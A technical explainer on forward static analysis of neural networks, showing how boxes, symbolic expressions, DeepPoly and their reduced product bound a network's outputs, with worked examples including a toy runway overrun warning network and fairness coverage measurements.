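# Forward static analysis of neural networks: propagating a set of inputs and checking the set of outputs

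## How forward analysis works and why an alarm may be false

Forward static analysis is a method for proving that a trained neural network behaves safely on every input in a given set. A program called the analyser encloses the set in a simple geometric shape. For each layer, it computes a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous shape. If the final shape contains only safe outputs, the network is safe on the entire set. Otherwise, the analyser raises an alarm, which tools usually print as "unknown". An alarm can mean that the network misbehaves on some input. But the final shape can also contain outputs that the network never produces, and if all the unsafe outputs in it are of this kind, the alarm is false.

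The method comes from the verification of ordinary software. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the underlying theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977. The avionics industry now uses it routinely. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the analyser Astrée, which checks flight software of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) applied the theory to a small network that predicts the position of a robot arm.

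Testing, the usual alternative, leaves some inputs unchecked. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a photograph in which each pixel may become brighter or darker by up to 0.1. If pixel values are real numbers, there are infinitely many versions of the photograph, and even at a computer's finite precision there are far too many to test one by one.

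### A network as a program without loops

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. This section covers feed-forward ReLU networks, the simplest common type. Their neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called its bias. This step is called affine. A neuron in a hidden layer then applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

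Such a network is already a program. Urban (2024) writes one out in full, in about a dozen lines, in the course slides *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*. Two lines read the inputs `x00` and `x01`. An affine step is an assignment such as `x10 = -0.31*x00 + 0.99*x01 - 0.63`, and a ReLU is a line such as `x10 = 0 if x10 < 0 else x10`.

A neural network is a program without loops, which makes it much easier to analyse than ordinary software. An analyser for ordinary code must find a description of the variables that stays true however often a loop repeats, and it may need special techniques to ensure that the search ends. For a network, one pass from the inputs to the outputs is enough. Recurrent networks, which process text and other sequences, are drawn with a loop, but as Albarghouthi points out, the loop runs once per item of the input, so for any given length one can write the repetitions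 out one after another.

### What the analyser has to prove

A property of a network f has two parts. The input specification X is the set of inputs on which the network must behave safely, and the safe set S is the set of outputs allowed for those inputs. Some authors call them the precondition and the postcondition. The property holds when every output that the network produces on inputs from X is in S. In symbols, this is f(X) ⊆ S, where f(X) is the set of all those outputs.

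The example that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Take an input c to which the network gives the correct class k, and a distance ε. Then

X is the set of inputs x in which every coordinate xᵢ is within ε of cᵢ, and S is the set of outputs y in which yₖ is greater than yⱼ for every class j other than k.

The network has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output, so the property means that changing each coordinate of c by at most ε never alters the answer. It does not cover inputs further from c.

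An output bound is a simpler property, which requires the network's single output to stay within an interval S = [l, h]. Pulina and Tacchella intended it for cases where an out-of-range value is unacceptable in itself, such as the dose of a drug or the reach of an industrial arm. Their input set X covers every combination of joint angles that the arm accepts, so the property is global rather than tied to a particular input.

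### Three steps

Forward analysis tries to establish f(X) ⊆ S as follows.

1. Enclose X in a shape from a chosen family. The family, together with rules for computing on its members, is an abstract domain.
2. Propagate the shape through the network. For each layer an abstract transformer turns a shape that encloses the layer's inputs into a shape that encloses all of its outputs.
3. Check whether the last shape lies inside S. This is the inclusion check. If it succeeds, the property holds; otherwise the analyser raises an alarm.

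The simplest domain consists of boxes, which record only an interval [l, u] for each neuron. Two rules of interval arithmetic are enough for a whole ReLU network. For an affine step y = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ + b, with each xᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the lower bound of y is b plus the sum over all i of the smaller of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ. The upper bound is the same sum with the larger of the two. The rule compares the two products because a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval. For a ReLU, the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both ends works because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and it works for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid, for the same reason.

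For local robustness with boxes, the inclusion check only compares bounds, because the box lies inside S exactly when the lower bound on the correct class's score is greater than the upper bound on every other class's score.

### Why a successful check is a proof

The computer stores a shape as a short description, such as two numbers per neuron for a box. The concretisation of a description A, written γ(A), is the set of points that A represents. If A consists of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], then γ(A) is the set of all pairs whose first number lies between 0 and 1 and whose second lies between 2 and 3.

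Let g be one layer and T its abstract transformer. T is sound if, for every shape A in the domain,

g(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(T(A)).

Running the real layer on any point of the shape gives a point in the new shape. The new shape may also contain other points. A set that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly others, is an over-approximation. The interval rules above are sound. If each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then each product cᵢxᵢ lies between the smaller and the larger of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ, so the sum of the products lies between the sum of the smaller values and the sum of the larger ones.

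Let the network have layers f₁, …, f_L. Let X₀ = X, and let Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁) be the exact set of values after layer i, so that X_L = f(X). Let A₀ be the shape that encloses X, and let Aᵢ = Tᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁) be the shape the analyser computes after layer i. The claim is that Xᵢ ⊆ γ(Aᵢ) for every i.

For i = 0 this holds because the analyser chose A₀ to enclose X. Suppose it holds for i − 1. Applying a function to a larger set gives a larger set of results (or the same one), so fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁) ⊆ fᵢ(γ(Aᵢ₋₁)). Soundness of Tᵢ gives fᵢ(γ(Aᵢ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(Aᵢ). Put together, Xᵢ ⊆ γ(Aᵢ), and the claim passes from each layer to the next until it reaches the last one:

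f(X) ⊆ γ(A_L).

If the inclusion check finds that γ(A_L) ⊆ S, then f(X) ⊆ S, so the property holds. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning it never proves a false property. This argument does not depend on boxes or ReLUs, so it applies to any domain and any type of layer whose transformer has been proved sound. It assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and a later section discusses rounding errors.

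Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A transformer that always returns the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound but proves nothing of interest. Users also want completeness, the ability to prove every true property. Cousot, one of the theory's founders, explains in the overview *Abstract Interpretation* that an unsound tool may pass an incorrect program, and an incomplete tool may raise false alarms about a correct one.

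### Why a failed check proves nothing

When the check fails, some part of γ(A_L) lies outside the safe set S. The proof guarantees only that γ(A_L) contains all the real outputs, so they may still all be inside S.

Two tiny networks show the difficulty. Both have one input x, with X = [0, 1], and the safe set is y > 0.

The first computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, using two identical hidden neurons. Its output is 0.5 for every input, so the property is true. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each hidden neuron and [0, 1] − [0, 1] + 0.5 = [−0.5, 1.5] for the output. Because this interval includes negative values, the analyser raises an alarm.

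The second network computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5], which again raises an alarm. This time the alarm is true, because the input 0.2 gives the output −0.3.

Both intervals have the same lower end, −0.5, so that number can't be used to tell the harmless network from the faulty one. The faulty network does output −0.5, at x = 0, but for the harmless network the analysis gets −0.5 by pairing the smallest value of one hidden neuron with the largest value of the other, as if they could vary separately. Albarghouthi calls the box domain non-relational because a box bounds each value and records no relation between values.

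### An example by hand

Urban works through a slightly larger network in which the same thing happens less visibly. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs, x30 and x31, one for each class. The property is local robustness around the point (0.5, 0.75), where each input can take any value in [0, 1]. At that point the outputs are 5.75 and 0.25, so the network picks the class of x30. The analyser therefore has to show that x30 > x31 for every input in the square.

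The table follows the calculation from layer to layer. All the hidden values are zero or more, so the ReLUs change nothing and the table leaves them out. The third column gives the intervals of the box analysis. The last two columns come from a different domain, described in the next section, which keeps a linear expression in the inputs for each neuron. Both inputs enter the first layer with equal weights, so the linear expressions depend only on their sum, s = x00 + x01, which ranges from 0 to 2.

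| Neuron | Computed as | Box | Expression in s | Range of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x10 | x00 + x01 + 4 | [4, 6] | s + 4 | [4, 6] |
| x11 | 0.5·x00 + 0.5·x01 + 3 | [3, 4] | 0.5s + 3 | [3, 4] |
| x20 | 2·x10 + 3·x11 | [17, 24] | 3.5s + 17 | [17, 24] |
| x21 | x10 − x11 | [0, 3] | 0.5s + 1 | [1, 2] |
| x30 | x20 − x21 − 14 | [0, 10] | 3s + 2 | [2, 8] |
| x31 | 0.5·x20 − 1.5·x21 − 8 | [−4, 4] | s − 1 | [−1, 1] |

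With boxes, the analysis gives [0, 10] for x30 and [−4, 4] for x31. The analyser raises an alarm because the lower bound of x30, 0, is not above the upper bound of x31, 4. With linear expressions, the analysis gives [2, 8] for x30 and [−1, 1] for x31. The lower bound of x30, 2, is now above the upper bound of x31, 1, which proves the property.

The two analyses first differ at x21. The box analysis computes its lower bound as 4 − 4 = 0, taking x10 from the corner where s = 0 and x11 from the corner where s = 2, but no input lies in both corners. Substituting the expressions before computing bounds cancels half of s and shrinks the interval from [0, 3] to [1, 2]. The later layers then amplify the excess width of the box interval.

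The expressions also show how far the network is from an error. The margin between the two outputs is (3s + 2) − (s − 1) = 2s + 3, which is never less than 3, so the alarm from the box analysis was false.

### Where alarms come from

An alarm can have four causes, and a single alarm may have more than one of them.

A check may fail because the property is false, even when the network is well trained by ordinary standards. Pulina and Tacchella tested a network that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. In its 141 training examples, that coordinate always lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, and the network's typical error on unseen examples was about 2.4 centimetres. When a check failed, their tool ran the real network on the suspicious input. If the output was safe, the tool made the abstraction finer and tried again. It found a real violation of the ±0.35 metre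 limits after eight such rounds, and found others at ±0.45 and ±0.55 metres. The narrowest limits it proved, of those tried, were ±0.575 metres, well outside the range of the training data.

The shape around X may be larger than X. For example, let X be the diagonal of the unit square, all the pairs (x, x) with x between 0 and 1. The smallest box that encloses it is the whole square. A network that computes y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 outputs 0.5 everywhere on the diagonal, but it outputs −0.5 at the corner (0, 1). An alarm caused by that output is false because (0, 1) is not in X, yet even an exact analysis of every later step would raise it. Local robustness as defined above avoids this problem because its X is already a box. The problem does arise when X is the set of all slightly rotated copies of a photograph. A rotation changes the pixels together, so a box around the copies also contains pictures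 that no rotation produces.

The analysis may lose precision inside the network. Boxes do so in affine layers, as at x21 above. Domains that record relations between neurons can handle affine layers exactly, but they can lose precision at an unstable ReLU, one whose computed input interval contains both negative and positive values. No single linear expression matches the ReLU over such an interval. Urban shows this by adding a layer to the same network. The new layer applies a ReLU to x31 = s − 1, which ranges over [−1, 1], to produce r. The new outputs are 1.5s + 2 − 2r and r. An analyser that keeps only the bounds 0 ≤ r ≤ 1 has to allow for s = 0 together with r = 1, where the margin 1.5s + 2 − 3r is −1. In the real network r is 0 when s is 0, and the margin never falls below 2. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm, even though it handled every affine step exactly.

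Finally, the output shape may be unable to express the comparison needed to check the property. Robustness depends on the difference between two outputs, but a box bounds each output separately. The analysis can instead treat the difference as one more affine step and bound it directly. In Urban's original network, x30 − x31 = 0.5·x20 + 0.5·x21 − 6. With the box intervals [17, 24] and [0, 3] for x20 and x21, interval arithmetic gives [2.5, 7.5]. The lower bound is positive, so boxes prove the property despite the precision lost at x21. The false alarm came from comparing the outputs' separate bounds.

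*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where even a better domain needs the difference between the outputs to be computed first. It analyses a two-input network with zonotopes, shapes that record linear relations between neurons. The intervals for the two outputs are [0.56, 2.05] and [−1.05, 1.64], which overlap, so comparing them does not prove the property. Computing the difference first lets the shared terms cancel and gives a lower bound of 0.11, which proves it. Boxes would have been enough in that network too. The difference is 1.5 − x5 + 2·x6, where x5 lies in [0.1, 1.3] and x6 in [0, 0.5], so it is at least 0.2. Boxes take less computation than zonotopes but give the better bound here, because the zonotope's approximation of an unstable ReLU allows slightly negative outputs.

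An alarm does not show which of these causes produced it. Finding out requires either an input in X that violates the property or a more precise analysis, for instance one that splits X into smaller pieces.

### Why accept an incomplete method

No automatic tool can decide every interesting property of every program, so a tool that always finishes and never proves anything false must sometimes fail to verify a correct program. Feed-forward ReLU networks are simpler than programs in general, and exact verification is possible for them, but the amount of computation it requires is an obstacle.

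Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study whether a given network has an input that meets a set of linear constraints and whose output meets another set of linear constraints. If the output constraints describe the unsafe outputs, such an input is a violation. The problem is NP-complete. It is among the hardest problems whose positive answers can be checked quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves any of these hardest problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

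The problem is in NP. Once we guess whether each ReLU passes its input or outputs zero, the network is affine and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. All the difficulty comes from the guesses, so if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The other half of the proof converts a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The sum of these values over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies all of them, so deciding whether the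 network can output that number solves the original problem. Because the network's inputs can also take intermediate values such as 0.4, the construction needs extra neurons to rule these out. An earlier proof, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, had a gap at this point and another in the first half, and Sälzer and Lange repaired both. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

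NP-completeness does not mean that exact verification must take exponential time. That stronger claim usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the hypothesis by giving a faster algorithm, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. This has not made verification faster in practice. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

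Forward analysis puts one shape around both branches of an unstable ReLU and moves on to the next layer, so it doesn't have to guess which branch applies, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. With boxes, the pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network once, since each neuron has two bounds instead of one value. Richer domains need more computation, but Singh and colleagues report that analysers built on them have handled networks of up to a million neurons.

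## A runway warning network analysed with four abstractions

A runway overrun warning tells the crew of an approaching aircraft to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) if the aircraft would not stop before the end of the runway. The warning depends on an estimate of the braking distance. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) explains why Airbus wants a neural network to make this estimate. The physical models that its engineers have qualified usually need a lot of memory and computing time, so they are hard to run on board. A small network, called a surrogate, would replace them.

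Urban's 2025 tutorial talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, analyses a toy runway warning network with twelve hidden neurons. Urban checks the same property in four abstract domains. Three raise an alarm, but the fourth proves the property, so the alarms are false.

### The network and the property

The network has six inputs, x00 to x05: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. Each is a number between −1 and 1. Four hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each follow, named x10 to x12, x20 to x22, and so on up to x42. The two outputs are x50 for landing and x51 for going around.

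A prime marks the value of a neuron before its ReLU, so x10 = ReLU(x10′). In the formula for x10′, speed has the weight 2.03 and slope the weight −2.10. The other four inputs have small positive weights, between 0.06 and 0.13, and the constant is 1.62. The outputs are

x50 = 2500 − 2.278·x40 + 0.181·x41 − 16.663·x42 and x51 = −x50.

The slides label the constant 2500 as the runway length, so x50 is the runway length minus an estimated braking distance. The network recommends landing when x50 is greater than x51, which happens exactly when the estimated distance is shorter than the runway.

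The input specification is the whole cube in which all six inputs range over [−1, 1], and the safe set is x50 > x51. In other words, on this runway the network must recommend landing under all conditions in the range. The analysis has to find a positive lower bound for the margin

x50 − x51 = 5000 − 4.556·x40 + 0.361·x41 − 33.326·x42.

Running the network with all inputs at zero gives a margin of about 4832.5. Running it with the first five inputs at 1 and the slope at −1 gives about 1271.7. Both values are safe, but they come from only two points of the cube.

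### Boxes

Interval arithmetic starts from [−1, 1] for every input. The absolute values of the weights of x10′ add up to 4.52, so x10′ lies within 4.52 of its constant 1.62, which gives [−2.90, 6.14]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 6.14]. The largest upper bound grows from 6.14 in the first hidden layer to 27.34, 162.18 and 1054.08 in the next three.

One neuron in the last hidden layer behaves differently. All three weights of x41′ are negative, it has no constant, and the neurons that feed it are never below zero. So x41′ is never positive, and x41 is always 0. The box analysis finds this without difficulty. For the other two neurons it computes [0, 1054.08] for x40 and [0, 191.11] for x42. The margin is then at least

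5000 − 4.556·1054.08 − 33.326·191.11 = −6171.35

and at most 5000. The analyser raises an alarm.

In the previous section, computing the difference between the outputs as a single affine step removed a false alarm. Here, both ways of computing the margin give the same interval, because x51 is exactly −x50 and so the smallest x50 and the largest x51 occur together.

The imprecision comes from earlier layers. The bound −6171.35 requires x40 and x42 to reach their maxima on the same input. But x30 has weight 2.30 in x40′ and −2.51 in x42′, so increasing it raises x40′ and lowers x42′. For instance, on the input with a margin of 1271.7, x40 is about 818 and x42 is 0.

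### Symbolic expressions

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attaches a linear expression to each neuron in addition to its interval. The previous section used such expressions on a network in which every ReLU passed its input unchanged. The complete rules follow.

- For an affine step, the analyser replaces each neuron of the previous layer by its expression, simplifies the result and computes an interval from it.
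- For a ReLU whose input interval [a, b] has a ≥ 0, it keeps the expression, because the ReLU changes nothing.
- For a ReLU with b ≤ 0, the expression becomes 0.
- For an unstable ReLU, with a < 0 < b, it discards the expression and introduces a fresh variable for the output. The only thing it records about this variable is the interval [0, b].

A small network from the same paper, which computes ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x − y), shows how the last rule loses precision. If x ranges over [4, 6] and y over [3, 4], then 2x + 3y is positive and x − y lies in [0, 3], so both ReLUs are stable. The output simplifies to x + 4y, whose range is [16, 22], but boxes give the wider range [14, 24].

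If y ranges over [4.5, 5] instead, the difference x − y lies in [−1, 1.5]. Its ReLU is then unstable, and the analyser replaces it with a fresh variable t in [0, 1.5]. The output becomes 2x + 3y − t, with the range [20, 27]. Boxes give the same interval, so the expressions don't tighten the range here. The true range is [21.5, 26]. The output could reach 20 only if 2x + 3y were at its minimum, which requires x = 4, while t was at its maximum, which requires x = 6. The analyser can't rule out this combination because it no longer records that t came from x − y.

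Almost every neuron in the runway network is unstable, so the symbolic analysis replaces its expression with a fresh variable. All three neurons of the first hidden layer are unstable, so the second layer starts from three fresh variables. In the second and third layers, all weights are positive and all constants are negative. Each neuron's lower bound is therefore its constant, reached when the fresh variables are zero. For x20′, this is −3.49. The upper bounds are far above zero, so these six neurons are also unstable. In the next layer, x40 and x42 are unstable and only x41 is stable. No expression refers to variables more than one layer back, and the symbolic analysis returns the same interval as boxes, [−6171.35, 5000], with the same alarm.

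The method does much better when the input set is small, because a small change to an input switches few ReLUs on or off. Yang and colleagues counted how many ReLUs each analysis could show to be stable for an MNIST image of a handwritten digit. Only pixels within δ of full brightness could change, and they could only get brighter. In a network with 600 hidden neurons and δ = 0.1, boxes alone showed 289 ReLUs to be stable, and boxes with symbolic expressions showed 589. At δ = 0.6 the numbers fell to 106 and 236. On another image, boxes could not prove the same network robust even at δ = 0.1, the smallest value tested, while boxes with symbolic expressions could do so up to 0.4. The runway property covers the full range of every input, which is close to the worst case for this domain.

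### DeepPoly

DeepPoly is a domain that keeps some of the relation between the input and the output of an unstable ReLU. Singh, Gehr and colleagues designed it specifically for neural networks in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). For each neuron, it stores a numeric interval [a, b] and linear lower and upper bounds in terms of earlier neurons.

An affine neuron needs no approximation, since both linear bounds are simply its formula. A stable ReLU is exact as well. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [a, b], the upper bound is the line

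b(x − a)/(b − a).

This line meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval, with value 0 at x = a and b at x = b. The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above the line between these two points.

The two natural lower bounds are the line 0 and the line x. Both are sound because max(0, x) is at least 0 and at least x. DeepPoly uses whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. This area is b(b − a)/2 with the line 0 and −a(b − a)/2 with the line x, so DeepPoly uses 0 when b ≤ −a and x when b > −a. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 would also be sound, and a later section describes tools that tune this slope.

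Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but an expression with p neurons that each have two lower bounds, all with positive coefficients, would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, one for each combination. The designers therefore allow only one lower bound per neuron.

When the lower line is x, DeepPoly records the interval [a, b] for the output, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The domain requires the interval to contain every value the two lines allow, and the line x allows values down to a. This affects the analysis of the runway network.

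### Back-substitution by hand

DeepPoly computes the numeric interval of an affine neuron by back-substitution. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its lower expression and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its upper expression. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then inserts their intervals. To find an upper bound, it does the same with the lower and upper expressions swapped.

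The modified example from Urban's course, which appeared in the previous section, is small enough to do on paper. Its inputs x00 and x01 lie in [0, 1], and s is their sum. The relevant neurons are

- x10 = s + 4 and x11 = 0.5·s + 3
- x20 = 2·x10 + 3·x11 and x21 = x10 − x11
- x30 = x20 − x21 − 14 and x31 = 0.5·x20 − 1.5·x21 − 8
- r = ReLU(x31)
- x40 = 0.5·x30 − 2·r + 1.

Only the ReLU that produces r is unstable. Its input x31 equals s − 1 and lies in [−1, 1]. The upper line is 0.5·x31 + 0.5. The lower line is 0 because b equals −a.

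For the lower bound of x40, the coefficient of r is negative, so the upper line replaces r:

x40 ≥ 0.5·x30 − 2·(0.5·x31 + 0.5) + 1 = 0.5·x30 − x31.

Substituting the formulas for x30 and x31 cancels x20 and leaves x21 + 1. Substituting the formula for x21 then gives x10 − x11 + 1. In terms of the inputs, this is 0.5·s + 2, which is always at least 2.

For the upper bound, the lower line 0 replaces r:

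x40 ≤ 0.5·x30 + 1 = 0.5·x20 − 0.5·x21 − 6 = 0.5·x10 + 2·x11 − 6 = 1.5·s + 2.

This is never more than 5, so DeepPoly bounds x40 by [2, 5]. The other output, r, is at most 1, so x40 is always larger and the property holds.

The symbolic domain keeps only the bounds 0 ≤ r ≤ 1, so it raises the false alarm described in the previous section. Its interval for x40 is [0, 5]. (Urban's slides give [−1, 4] because their symbolic calculation leaves out the constant 1 in x40.) DeepPoly avoids the false alarm because its upper line ties r to x31. Under that line, r can be close to 1 only when s is close to 2, where 1.5·s is also large. DeepPoly is still not exact. The true range of x40 is [2, 3.5], but DeepPoly's upper bound is 5 because its lower line for r stays at 0, although r must grow with s.

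An analyser can also stop early and insert the stored intervals of a hidden layer. This reduces computation but affects precision irregularly.

| Back-substitution stops at | Interval for x40 |
|---|---|
| x30 and r | [0, 5] |
| x20 and x21 | [2, 5.5] |
| x10 and x11 | [1, 5] |
| the inputs | [2, 5] |

The lower bound is worse at x10 and x11 than one step earlier. At x21 the analyser can use the stored interval [1, 2], which came from an earlier substitution all the way to the inputs. At x10 and x11 it has separate intervals, [4, 6] and [3, 4], so it subtracts the largest x11 from the smallest x10. Every row is sound, so an analyser may compute several and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

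Full back-substitution is the most computationally intensive part of DeepPoly. According to Singh and colleagues, the computation per neuron grows in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's width.

### DeepPoly on the runway network

In the first hidden layer of the runway network, x10′ lies in [−2.90, 6.14]. The positive side is longer, so DeepPoly uses the lower line x, and the bounds are

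x10′ ≤ x10 ≤ 0.68·x10′ + 1.97.

The negative side is longer for x11 and x12, so their lower line is 0. Their upper lines are 0.40·x11′ + 1.98 and 0.44·x12′ + 2.81.

The upper bounds in the next layer are lower than in the box analysis. For x20′, the bound falls from 25.30 to 21.90. The slope input x05 enters x10′ with weight −2.10 and x12′ with weight 1.42, so x10 and x12 can't both reach their maximum on the same input. The box analysis treats these weights separately, while back-substitution combines them in one expression, where they partly cancel.

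The lower bounds get worse because back-substitution replaces a ReLU's output by its input wherever the lower line is x. The value −2.90 that DeepPoly allows for x10 therefore passes into the second layer, where positive weights enlarge it, and the same happens in the third and fourth. The lower bound is −8.71 for x20′, −55.63 for x30′ and −467.10 for x40′. In the real network, x40′ cannot fall below −4.10, because its three inputs are non-negative, its weights are positive and its constant is −4.10.

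The same weakness affects x41, which is always 0 in the real network. DeepPoly allows negative values for x30, x31 and x32, and the negative weights of x41′ turn these into positive contributions, so the analysis gives x41 an upper bound of 118.63.

DeepPoly computes the interval [−1424.80, 9072.12] for the margin. The lower end is much closer to zero than with boxes, but it is still negative, so the analyser raises an alarm. The upper end is higher than the 5000 that boxes give, so neither interval contains the other.

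### Combining the two domains

Since both intervals are sound, the true margin lies in their intersection, [−1424.80, 5000]. Its lower end is still negative, so running the two analyses separately and comparing their results at the end doesn't help.

A reduced product combines domains that exchange information during the analysis. It goes back to a 1979 paper by the Cousots. Urban's version here runs the symbolic domain and DeepPoly side by side. At each neuron, both compute a numeric interval and continue with the intersection, which has the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

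The combination is sound because every value that the neuron can take lies in both intervals, and therefore in their intersection. DeepPoly's ReLU lines over the smaller interval are then correct for every input value that occurs. The inductive proof from the previous section still holds when the intersection of the two shapes replaces the single shape.

The next table follows the exchange through the network. The rows for the hidden neurons give intervals before the ReLU.

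| Value | Symbolic alone | DeepPoly alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x20′ | [−3.5, 25.3] | [−8.7, 21.9] | [−3.5, 21.9] |
| x30′ | [−2.6, 119.0] | [−55.6, 108.6] | [−2.6, 108.6] |
| x40′ | [−4.1, 1054.1] | [−467.1, 950.4] | [−4.1, 950.4] |
| x41′ | [−274.6, 0] | [−247.2, 118.6] | [−247.2, 0] |
| x42′ | [−333.4, 191.1] | [−142.2, 162.1] | [−137.2, 96.3] |
| x50 − x51 | [−6171.35, 5000] | [−1424.80, 9072.12] | [670.04, 5000] |

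In the first four rows, the product takes the better of the two domains' bounds on each side. The lower bounds of x20′, x30′ and x40′ come from the symbolic domain, whose fresh variables are never negative, and the upper bounds come from DeepPoly. The product improves on both domains for x42′, where its upper bound of 96.3 is lower than either of theirs, and for the final result, where its lower bound of 670.04 is far above their −6171.35 and −1424.80.

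The extra precision comes from DeepPoly's upper lines. At x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, the line b(x − a)/(b − a) has height −ab/(b − a), which shrinks as a approaches zero. For x40′, DeepPoly alone has a = −467.1 and b = 950.4, so the line is 313.2 above the ReLU's output at x = 0. With a = −4.1, it is only 4.1 above. Since x40 enters the margin with weight −4.556, these gaps lower the bound at that point by about 1427 and 19, respectively.

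Sharper lines in the second and third layers have the same effect on the neurons after them, which lowers the bound for x42′ to 96.3. If the two domains share their bounds only in the last hidden layer, and not in these earlier ones, the lower end of the margin is about −36 and the analyser still raises an alarm.

Correcting x41 contributes nothing to the proof, although the error in x41 is the most obvious one in DeepPoly's analysis. The weight of x41 in the margin is positive, so overestimating x41 can only raise the margin's upper end. DeepPoly's lower line for x41 is 0, which is already exact.

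The runway length, 2500, appears only in the output layer, so changing it changes the margin by twice as much and leaves every hidden neuron unchanged. The runway would have to be longer than about 5586 for the analysis to prove that the network recommends landing with boxes or the symbolic domain, longer than about 3212 with DeepPoly, and longer than about 2165 with the product. The input with the margin of 1271.7 has an estimated braking distance of just over 1864. For that input, the network recommends going around on a runway of 1864, the length Urban uses for another property later in the talk, so an alarm at that length would be true. For lengths between about 1864 and 2165, the product raises an alarm, but neither the analysis nor this one input shows whether it is false.

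### Measurements on other networks

In *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Mazzucato and Urban (2021) tested reduced products on a different kind of property. They trained five small networks on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their tool, Libra, checks whether the prediction can change when only the person's gender changes.

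Libra first runs a forward analysis on the whole input space. A region is ready for the next stage if the network gives the same answer throughout, or if the number of unstable ReLUs is within a set limit, five in this experiment. Otherwise Libra cuts the region in half and analyses each half the same way, until the pieces reach a minimum size. It leaves out pieces of that size that still have too many unstable ReLUs. A slower, exact backward analysis then searches the remaining regions for bias.

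The table shows coverage, the share of the input space that Libra did not have to leave out. The product combined DeepPoly and the symbolic domain with a third domain, Neurify, which also keeps a linear lower and upper bound for each neuron but uses different bounds for unstable ReLUs. The figures are averages over five runs.

| ReLUs in the network | Boxes | Symbolic | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
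|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.81% | 98.72% | 98.37% | 98.51% | 99.44% |
| 12 | 69.10% | 76.70% | 66.39% | 64.58% | 77.29% |
| 20 | 41.01% | 56.11% | 56.10% | 53.06% | 68.23% |
| 40 | 0.35% | 34.72% | 38.69% | 41.22% | 51.18% |
| 45 | 1.74% | 43.78% | 51.21% | 50.59% | 55.53% |

The product had the highest coverage on every network, but its lead varied from less than one percentage point to about twelve. Among the single domains, none was always the best. On the network with 12 ReLUs, even boxes did better than DeepPoly. Mazzucato and Urban suggest that the symbolic domain does well on the three smallest networks because the other two linear domains sometimes give a ReLU a negative lower bound. The same weakness worsens DeepPoly's result on the runway network.

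Libra can count a region as covered and then find bias there, so these percentages are not success rates for safety proofs. Coverage depends largely on how many ReLUs a domain can show to be stable, but also on how finely Libra may cut the input space. When Mazzucato and Urban halved the minimum region size for the network with 20 ReLUs, the product's coverage rose to 95.48%, and the best single domain, Neurify, reached 92.33%.

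A product runs all of its component domains, so a single pass takes longer. On the network with 40 ReLUs, the whole analysis took 38 minutes 27 seconds with the product, compared with 37 minutes 16 seconds for DeepPoly and 10 minutes 33 seconds for Neurify. But a more precise first stage can save time, because it needs fewer cuts and passes fewer regions to the exact analysis. Mazzucato and Urban measured this on the network with 20 ReLUs by letting Libra run until it covered the entire input space. On four processors, the product finished in about 6 hours 43 minutes. The symbolic domain, the fastest single domain, took 7 hours 39 minutes, and boxes took more than 19 hours.

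## Image classifiers and zonotopes

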